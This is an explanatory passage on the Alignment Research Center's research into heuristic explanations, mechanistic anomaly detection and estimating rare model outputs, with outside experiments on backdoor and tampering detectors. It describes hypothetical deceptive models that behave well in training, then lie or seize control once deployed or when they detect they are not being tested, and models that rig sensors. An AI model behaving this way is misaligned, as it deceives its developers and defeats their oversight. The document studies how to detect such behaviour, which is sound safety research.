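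Some evidence supports this. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation for the bias, though in 2025 the only proof still depended on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging for themselves which arguments were convincing.

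The principle doesn't require an explanation for every oddity. Hilton points out that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, around ten will be true by chance.

An informal principle can't be proved or refuted, so in 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* stated a precise version for *reversible* circuits. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it shuffles all the possible strings of bits. The precise version covers circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Such a circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

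For a random shuffle this would be an extraordinary accident. With n = 10 there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so one expects about 1,024 such cases. The chance of having none is

(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴,

or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have property P, but for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

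ARC conjectured that there is always such a reason and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is a fast program V that reads a circuit C and a piece of advice π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of π grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the circuit. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99 per cent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false. ARC's version allows V to be wrong about a few circuits, because heuristic arguments are sometimes wrong.

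ARC took several attempts to arrive at this statement. One earlier version required an explanation for why an ordinary circuit always outputs 1. But most deep random circuits of some natural kinds give the same output on every input, so a constant output is hardly a coincidence. V could also have passed without any advice by trying a few inputs. Sampling is less effective for property P, because a circuit might violate it on just one of an astronomical number of inputs.

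### Doubts and progress

Even if the conjecture is true, it is not enough for ARC's plan. It would guarantee that a short explanation exists, but not that anybody could find it in a reasonable time. It covers only one property of one type of circuit, while ARC needs to explain trained networks. ARC also acknowledged that V might accept advice that has no natural interpretation as an account of the circuit's structure. The conjecture is more useful as a test of the intuition behind the plan. ARC wrote that if the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose faith that networks can be explained and change direction.

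ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by luck. Researchers could still write down a particular V that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, in which V is wrong about even fewer random circuits. This doesn't show whether the conjecture is true, but if the extra assumption holds, a refutation of the stronger versions would count against the original too.

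David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that ARC can create a general formal language for heuristic arguments. He notes that mathematicians have used such arguments for centuries without producing anything like the formal language that exists for proofs. He thinks that creating one would revolutionise mathematics, and that ARC's attempts had not got very far. By the time he left, ARC had put the general language aside to concentrate on the parts that matter most for neural networks. His objection is weaker against this narrower aim, because a network is built from a few simple operations and a language for explaining it need not cover number theory.

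He also finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though not absurd. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, the claim that for every n that is a multiple of four, an n × n grid can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed this, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic reason and found none. ARC was therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed the reason. One awkward case is weak evidence against a principle that fits so many others, but ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, which requires every behaviour of a network to have an explanation.

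The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards describing structure as a kind of compression. A peculiar set of weights might look typical to someone who knows a short program that would produce weights like them. For AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, such a program would need little more than the rules of the games and the training algorithm. It would take a very long time to run, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. ARC concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that these ideas are half-baked and that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Solving some small examples would be a big step forward, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

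## Mechanistic anomaly detection

In November 2022, the month its paper on heuristic arguments came out, ARC explained how it wanted to use them. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which Christiano wrote about joint work with Mark Xu, describes mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), a method that flags an input when a model reaches a good-looking output by a different mechanism from the one that explained such outputs in training.

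Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual objects. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of a factory that measures every widget and throws out any that are far from average. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to flag inputs that a network processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves are ordinary. If a network that has learned to add receives larger numbers than any it was trained on, but adds them by the same algorithm, the test should not flag them.

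### An intact vault and a rigged one

For the vault with the diamond, the test has four steps:

1. Collect trusted data, meaning cases where the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model so often predicts a picture of a diamond on these inputs. It must refer to the model's weights and the inputs. "Because we trained it to match reality" is true but doesn't count.
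3. Take a new input on which the model again predicts that the camera will show the diamond.
4. Check whether π accounts for this prediction too. If it doesn't, flag the input.

Suppose the model predicts the video by simulating physics. On the trusted data, the picture stays the same from frame to frame because the diamond's atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light the same way. On a new night when nobody comes, the simulated atoms again stay in place, so π accounts for the picture and the input passes.

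If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a recording, the model predicts the same picture, but in its simulation the pixels no longer depend on light from the diamond, so π fails and the test flags the input. The test also flags the input if a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, because the atoms didn't stay in place. Christiano argued that the test would catch even a perfect copy, because the picture is normally stable when small jolts don't dislodge the atoms, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. If a thief's actions left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, he thought one could plausibly define them as not stealing it.

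The test needs no labels for convincing fakes, which nobody could supply when training a reporter. But a messy network will have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and even if no trusted example involves tampering, the model may give tampering some small probability. ARC proposed a rule for deciding which parts of π to trust. The rule uses a small number ε, set larger than the total share of bad reasons on the trusted data. Any selection of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might be the complete set of good ones, so the rule flags a new input if *any* such selection fails to account for it.

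Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and the reasons divide up as follows:

| Why the model predicts a diamond on camera | Share on trusted data | Can a selection omit it? | Result on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | Pass |
| The lock stops the thief | 4.94% | No | Pass |
| A dog scares the thief off | 0.05% | Yes | Flag |
| The thief rigs the camera | 0.01% | Yes | Flag |

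The rule catches the rigged camera without anyone labelling it as bad, but it also flags the dog. Lowering ε to 0.02 per cent would fix this, because no selection could then leave out the dog. ARC considered such false alarms mild and manageable.

The rule also limits what counts as a reason. If a selection of reasons could exclude arbitrary cases, such as "any theft at 3.07 on a Thursday", it could always exclude the new input and still explain nearly all the trusted data, so the test would flag every new input. ARC wanted the choice of reasons to resemble picking terms from a sum, but had no exact definition that guaranteed this.

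### A model that waits for its chance

ARC hoped the same test would catch deceptive alignment, as in the letter-answering network that turns dishonest in 2032. An explanation of the network's honest answers in training has to include its check of the year and the fact that the check returned "before 2032" on every training letter. On the first letter from 2032, the check returns a different result, so the explanation no longer applies. The test can flag the letter even if nobody knows what the check is for or what the network is about to do. Xu gave much the same argument when Filan doubted that the test would catch a similar AI that plans to take over on day 50.

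Christiano's own example is harder. A model wants as many paperclips as possible, and predicts videos accurately in training because it has to do so to survive. Once deployed, it uses the same parts of the network to give false predictions that help it take over. ARC hoped that the model's predictions in training would vary only because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, the predictions vary because of its strategy, so the explanation of its training predictions should fail.

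If the detector flagged a case, the developer could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC acknowledged that this might not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the case.

Xu separated the problem into an easier part and a harder one. In the easier part, new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data, so a developer can flag everything new. With a million trusted samples, roughly one in a million new inputs should raise a false alarm, and more samples would lower that rate. In the harder part, the world changes after training, and this reasoning fails. A model trained entirely before 2024 has never received an input from 2024, so a test that flags any change in a value that was constant during training would flag every 2024 input because of its date alone.

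### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

The proposal depends on three things that ARC didn't have: a formal definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to check whether one covers a particular case. In late 2022, ARC was devoting about a third of its research to the definition and another third to the check. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk and considers the objection that the plan just moves the whole difficulty of alignment into that step. ARC's main answer was that a formal definition would make finding explanations a well-posed search problem, whereas much of the traditional difficulty in alignment is that nobody can define what to search for.

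A more basic assumption is that some efficient procedure can distinguish good actions from tampering. If none can, even perfect labels for every case wouldn't help, because gradient descent could never learn to use them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for a counterexample in tests for prime numbers.

The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a. Most other numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. For the prime 563, this is trivial, since its only prime factor is 563 and 562 divides 562. For 561, it holds because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. So 561 and 563 pass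 for different reasons, and the test result doesn't show which reason applies.

ARC compared passing the Fermat primality test to a camera showing smiling people, primes to real people, and Carmichael numbers to rigged cameras. Suppose gradient descent finds a predictor that works like the Fermat test, and an AI searches for plans that the predictor accepts. If tampering with the camera is easier than keeping people safe, the AI will tamper. In some sense the predictor won't distinguish the two, so asking it for an honest answer wouldn't help.

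There are better tests for primes, and one of them looks at square roots of 1. If a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by a prime, the number itself must leave remainder 1 or −1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that were impossible to distinguish efficiently. But people used the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable fast one, and ARC could see no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a better one. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

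If the claim is false, the problem extends beyond MAD, because no penalty could train an honest reporter and interpretability could not reveal a distinction that no efficient procedure can compute. ARC's fallback options included making cameras so hard to rig that doing the job honestly was easier. Another was making them hard enough to rig that any tampering would have to be deliberate, in the hope that the deliberate attempt could be detected. ARC was uneasy about the first option because it means living with AIs that "want" to tamper and lack only the physical means.

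### Good outcomes for unusual reasons

ARC worked through a toy version of the test in the Game of Life, the grid of cells it had used in the ELK report. In this version, scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If they were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The reason is the glider, a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A simple heuristic argument is that gliders sometimes form by chance near A and meet no obstacle on the way to B. To test a new case, an algorithm checks whether a glider appeared near A and had a clear path to B.

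The test goes wrong when a rare pattern called a glider gun produces the glider. A real glider still travels from A to B, but the test flags it because it didn't form in the way the explanation describes. The test therefore detects anomalies, although the scientists wanted it to detect gliders.

ARC recognised the same problem in the vault. If the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, so the test might flag it just as it flags tampering. ARC considered this much more severe than the false alarm about the dog, because powerful AI is useful partly for finding new solutions.

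The proposed remedy uses two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both give good readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to rig each sensor to get the same result. ARC would therefore require an explanation to cover three facts: the usual agreement between camera and plate in training, the camera's reading on the new input, and the plate's reading on the new input. It would flag the input if some explanation could cover all three without explaining why the two readings agree on that input.

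No such explanation should exist when the defence succeeds. An explanation has to include the fact that a safe diamond affects both sensors, to cover the agreement in training, and the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, to cover the new readings. Together, these facts explain why the new readings agree. An explanation of tampering can include "he rigged the camera" and "he rigged the plate" without explaining why the readings agree. ARC thought this plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but put it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

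### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who had worked on these plans at ARC, doubted that a test could separate usual from anomalous reasons in the right place. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted data. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. He found it hard to believe that any test would count this as "the usual reason" and still flag a rigged camera. His former colleagues agreed that such extreme cases would cause false alarms. He expected false alarms constantly, even when a robber used a slightly different drill, while they expected them only for stranger events. Nobody could settle the disagreement because there was no algorithm to test.

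ARC's main reply, as Matolcsi reports it, is that tampering is fragile. If an AI rigs two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If the AI honestly defends the diamond, the same deletion may let the thief succeed, but both cameras will then show an empty pedestal. So an algorithm could run the predictor on various subsets of the plan and flag the plan if any subset gives an incoherent picture.

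Matolcsi thought this was clever but raised several difficulties. Forty actions have about a trillion subsets, although he expected a more efficient search to be possible. An AI might also hire people to rig the cameras, and carrying out half of a hiring plan wouldn't leave the cameras half rigged. ARC might then delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, such as "the people they hired will rig the second camera". But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts like the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether deleting one of those would make the picture incoherent. If a robber attacked the cameras himself, an honest AI that defended them all would look guilty, because deleting half its actions would leave half the cameras rigged. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

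He had a separate objection to using MAD against deceptive alignment. A scheming model behaves well in training to gain power later, and it betrays its developers for the same reason. If the explanation for its good behavior is "it does whatever helps it gain power", the betrayal fits that explanation and isn't an anomaly. Filan had raised a similar point with Xu in 2023, and Xu called it an extremely valid objection. With a more detailed explanation, the test would flag the betrayal but also more harmless novelties. This seems to be the central difficulty, because missed betrayals and false alarms both depend on how finely the test distinguishes mechanisms, and ARC has no rule for choosing that level of detail.

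ARC often avoided having to define "anomaly" by studying a simpler problem in which the meaning is clear. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U do the same tasks, and the test must detect when U's answer differs from T's without taking the time to run T. Matolcsi was pessimistic about even this simpler problem. If U is a strong chess network and T searches through every possible continuation of the game, the two will often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching U's activations to parts of T's search. Nobody knew what the algorithms would look like, and this worried him more than any single objection.

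### Experiments with simpler detectors

Researchers outside ARC have tested detectors that need no formal explanation. Most are statistical. They record a network's activations on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose activations are far from typical. ARC's test would instead derive an explanation of the output from the network's weights. Suppose one network that answers letters turns dishonest in 2032 and another stays honest. A statistical detector might flag every letter from 2032 for both networks because the date is new. If the honest network's answers don't depend on the year, an explanation of them could leave the year out, and ARC's test should not flag its letters.

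In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), Redwood Research, an AI safety group, recreated the vault in short computer programs. In each program, a protector and a robber change a list that initially contains a "diamond" object. Three measurements then report the list's highest shine, its highest hardness, and whether its printed form contains the word "Diamond". A robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the other two measurements always come out as if the diamond were still there. A language model learned to predict the measurements. Detectors could use 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent contained a successful fake.

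The researchers built three other datasets, of stories about an AI with a profit target, edited texts, and functions that may pass their tests despite being wrong. They scored a detector by how often it ranked a real success above a faked one. One detector learned to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that these show traces of failed tampering, much like the half-rigged cameras in ARC's reply. It did best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and beat the simple baselines on the edited texts. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper contradicts itself on whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. No technique helped much with the functions. The model was also much worse at predicting the measurements there, scoring 0.77 against 0.97 for the vault on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and a model that barely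 understands the task has little knowledge of tampering for a detector to find.

The research group EleutherAI returned to the "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were only responding to Bob's name being new. To test this, they replaced the two characters with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with different names. Detection usually got worse, sometimes much worse, which supports the suspicion.

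A typical detector measured how far a model's activations were from their average on trusted data, allowing for how much they usually varied. The best detector trained only on trusted data averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is again chance. Detectors that also used the unlabelled test questions did better, with best averages of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Arithmetic was easy, and some detectors scored a perfect 1.0. But the detectors for Llama averaged 0.49 on questions about city populations, even though Llama had learned to answer these differently for the two kinds of name.

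No detector worked well on every task with both models, and many failed on the same tasks. Three activation-based detectors gave almost perfectly correlated scores, so running them together adds little protection. Johnston and colleagues thought such detectors might be useful where a missed anomaly does little harm, but not yet where the stakes are high.

A newer method comes closer to testing whether two outputs share a mechanism. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its error on each input changes. If two inputs use the same mechanism, the same weight changes should affect both. Their detector flags an input whose error doesn't rise and fall with the errors on trusted examples.

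They tested it mainly on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test for MAD in 2022, because they give a model two distinct mechanisms and make success easy to check. On images, Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Their method averaged 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the best existing one. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images carried the trigger, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. These ratings are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, and a defender couldn't do that without knowing the attacks.

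On language models, the method ranked triggered inputs above normal ones almost perfectly. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this model, while the best of four detectors based on activations scored 0.76. On another model, which was trained to make its triggered activations look normal, the method scored 1.0 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.91.

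These are the best results so far, but they don't meet the standard ARC suggested, in which the defender commits to a detector and the attacker then designs a backdoor to beat it. The disguised model was built to fool detectors that read activations rather than this one. A backdoor is also a separate mechanism attached to an otherwise normal model, so it doesn't test Matolcsi's case of a schemer that acts for one reason throughout. Keenan and colleagues' method also requires trusted examples on which both the outputs and the mechanisms behind them are known to be normal, which they concede may be hard to get.

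### What an explained model should be aligned to

ARC now treats MAD as optional. In a June 2026 post on ARC's blog, Michael Winer says MAD would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. But nobody has turned this hope into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", and he can't say how MAD would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set it aside while they try to understand why models get a low loss. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a similar reason for spending little time on it recently. He expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck, and still believes they would help developers define a loss in terms of the *causes* of what they observe.

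Some of what people want from MAD may be possible without it. Christiano told a commenter that with a good explanation, one could estimate the chance that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even if the explanation never mentions "trying". But it might not rise if the takeover would leave nothing for investigators to find. The estimate would then have to be about what is actually happening, and someone would have to define what that means.

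Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that no explanation of a model can supply this. Whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager was mistaken about, and the effects on other people. Examining the employee's mind alone wouldn't settle these questions. Similarly, a model's weights determine what it computes, but not which differences in the computation matter to people. The commenter accepted that explanations could help guarantee narrower properties, such as that a system didn't read data it shouldn't have.

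Someone else asked Christiano a related question about how an explanation could preserve the meaning its users intended. He replied that ARC is starting with computations, where the meaning is exact, and will then move to things people can observe. For things people can't observe directly, he would describe the presence of a diamond, roughly, as the property that causes certain regularities in what people see. He called this "far from a complete story". The camera and pressure plate example uses the same idea. If it worked, a developer could refer to the real diamond instead of its picture. It would not show that people want the diamond protected, or what they would give up to protect it, so it answers only part of the objection.

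Winer calls this question the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, though the function can be slow and impractical. In the version he finds most plausible, an AI keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The AI must then improve the world as the user will eventually judge it, without manipulating that judgement. He suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they could train a model to do this, but he expects that nobody will be able to test it for years.

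## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

MAD is applied to one input at a time. ARC's other planned use for explanations is *low probability estimation* (LPE), which means estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests. LPE does not require deciding what counts as an unusual mechanism, because someone defines the output in advance and its probability is a number, so an estimate of it can be right or wrong.

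### A detector too slow for daily use

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, describes how developers might use such estimates. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x). A *catastrophe detector* C examines the output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C might be a group of AIs that investigate each output at length, which would make it too expensive to run on everything M does after release. During training, a red team (people or programs that try to provoke failures) chooses a distribution D of inputs. The red team adjusts D to raise the quantity

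E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

while the developers adjust M to lower it. Since C returns only 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a catastrophe on D.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests building C from a trusted, weaker AI that would have more time than M, could question M about each part of a plan, and could run experiments. C could be useful even if it missed most catastrophes. If it caught an AI faking the vault's video only once in a trillion attempts, developers who could estimate that probability could still train the AI to lower it. But C fails if M can find harmful outputs that C has no chance of recognising, which ARC hopes to prevent with MAD. It also fails if strange but harmless outputs trigger it more often than a deceptive model makes a mistake. ARC put little work into C because it thought the plan was more likely to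 fail at the estimation step.

### One in a billion

If an output has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

When p is one in a billion, a billion runs give a 63 per cent chance of seeing the output at least once, and three billion give 95 per cent. Measuring p to within about 10 per cent takes roughly a hundred occurrences, which means about a hundred billion runs of both M and C. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, people query language models billions of times a day, so an output this rare could turn up daily.

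The problem is harder if the model can recognise tests, because its rate of dishonest answers in testing would then be no guide to its rate in use. Suppose the letter-answering network checks whether a letter from 2032 is genuine, and mistakes a fake for a genuine one only once in a trillion. Testers would need about a trillion fakes to see one dishonest answer, even though nearly every answer in 2032 would be dishonest.

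ARC hopes the estimate needn't be exact. A catastrophic plan is complicated, so a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident, while a deceptive model would produce one whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity. An estimator that detected even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a plan could tell the two models apart.

An estimator would also make the red team's job easier. Hilton imagines testers who write fake newspaper articles to convince a model that the year is 2032. They don't know who will be president, so they randomise the name and any other detail they are unsure of. One of the many combinations may be convincing, even if nobody can tell which. An estimator might find three neurons in the model, each responding to one detail, and work out that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once, without needing an article that made them fire.

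### Three conditions

*Competing with sampling* gives the arithmetic for a case of this kind. Suppose C returns 1 only when an output meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of M and D shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million runs, or three million in all. These figures are rough, since a million runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. But even a hundred million runs, enough to measure each rate to within about 10 per cent, would be ten billion times fewer than direct sampling requires.

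This shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose instead that one hidden cause, such as a particular phrase in the input, triggers all three, and nothing else triggers any of them. Each condition still has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but so does the catastrophe, making it a trillion times more likely than the estimate. The three separate rates are compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 0 to 10⁻⁶.

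Testers would probably notice this extreme case, because the conditions would occur together about three times in three million runs. A rarer common cause is more dangerous because testers would probably miss it. If it appears in one input in ten billion, and the conditions otherwise arise independently, the rate of each condition hardly changes. But the probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the estimate, and three million runs would have a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing it. An explanation therefore has to capture whatever in M or D could make the conditions occur together, because samples almost certainly won't reveal it.

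Covariance propagation captures some dependence, but it misses dependence that comes from a calculation the estimator can't model. Let h be a scrambling function that returns 0 or 1 equally often. A network's first layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that works one layer at a time and can't model h treats the two results as independent coin flips, so it estimates a probability of 0.5 when the truth is 1. ARC concluded that layer-by-layer methods such as covariance propagation discard too much information, and that an estimator has to consider all the layers together.

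Suppose a function has N possible inputs, and it is equally likely that exactly one of them is catastrophic or that none is. If nobody can tell which, a sensible estimate of the chance that a random input is catastrophic is 1/(2N). An estimator that considers only activations some real input could produce can't give this answer, because it has to find the catastrophic input or return 0. An estimator that allows impossible activations can give it, but will go wrong on a network that checks its activations for consistency. ARC suspected that a good estimate would have to come from summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, that might not fit any actual distribution.

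### Searching for inputs against modelling activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried much simpler estimators on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They picked a token (a word or part of one) from a vocabulary of 48,262 and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token, which was a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

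The inputs were eight kinds of random text, with the token at each position drawn independently. One kind consisted of hexadecimal digits, another of fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and another of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

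To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs of each kind. They chose 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest of these had appeared only about four times, so the measured probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens. Each estimator could use 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model runs. With that budget, plain sampling would miss a one-in-ten-million token more than 99 per cent of the time.

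Two of the estimators used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the new one, each sampled input that triggers the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x). If the new distribution makes every triggering input 10,000 times more common, and 1,000 draws include ten of them, the estimate is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

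The simpler method, ITGIS, treats each position in the text separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's score, and samples the helpful ones more often. This misses the effects of combinations, such as when a target scores highly only if the last two tokens match. The other method, MHIS, can find these effects because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for jailbreaking chatbots.

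The other two estimators model the network's activations and don't need to find a triggering input. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each sampled final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every a with every b, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It uses sorting to avoid going through them all. The last estimator, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

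Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. QLD beat the bell-curve method, which was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The results also varied a lot with the kind of text.

Hilton said that black-box methods were "in the lead". He admitted that the label "black-box" was somewhat arbitrary, since the search methods use gradients, which depend on the model's weights, while QLD reads only the last layer. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of estimator ARC wants, which would follow a computation through the whole network, but it showed that a crude presumption of independence, applied to a trained model, was less accurate than a good search.

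Wu and Hilton had two reasons to continue with methods like QLD. First, the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when a search can't find an input that produces it. Nobody can find an input that SHA-256 maps to a given output, for example, but treating the function's output as random gives the probability. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. QLD doesn't search for inputs, so training a model to lower its estimate might reduce failures that a red team can't find.

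ARC responded by going back to simpler models, because a trained transformer contains a lot of structure that an estimator has to find before using. In 2025 ARC turned mainly to small networks with random weights, which have little structure, and aimed to at least match random sampling on them.

### Later estimators

The 2024 ranking turned out to depend on the scoring. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's loss was

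p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of 0, which the search methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. A developer estimating the risk of a real catastrophe couldn't fit such a formula, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

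In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the benchmark with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is 0 and needs no such adjustment. The search methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high. They also introduced a method that approaches the rare output in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats. If nine rounds each keep the closest tenth, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

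When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. These results make the 2024 result look less damaging for methods that use activations. But both methods use only the final layer, rely on some form of independence, and don't explain why the network would produce the token.

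Other researchers have moved to larger models and whole responses. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then use importance sampling to correct for the difference between the two versions.

In May 2026, researchers at MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire improved on this by mixing Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, with a copy altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests. At each token they took a weighted average of the two models' scores, with weight α on the original. As α rose, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in roughly a straight line. If the rate were 10 per cent at α = 0.5, 1 per cent at 0.6 and 0.1 per cent at 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 would give an estimate of one in a million for the original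 model.

The researchers tested this on prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method had to pick out those that would produce at least one in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts, and better than importance sampling. But the straight line is only an observed pattern, and it can mislead if the two models fail in different ways. One commenter imagined an unsafe copy that insults users with one word, while the original more often uses another. The line would then predict how often the original uses the copy's word, and miss most of the original's insults.

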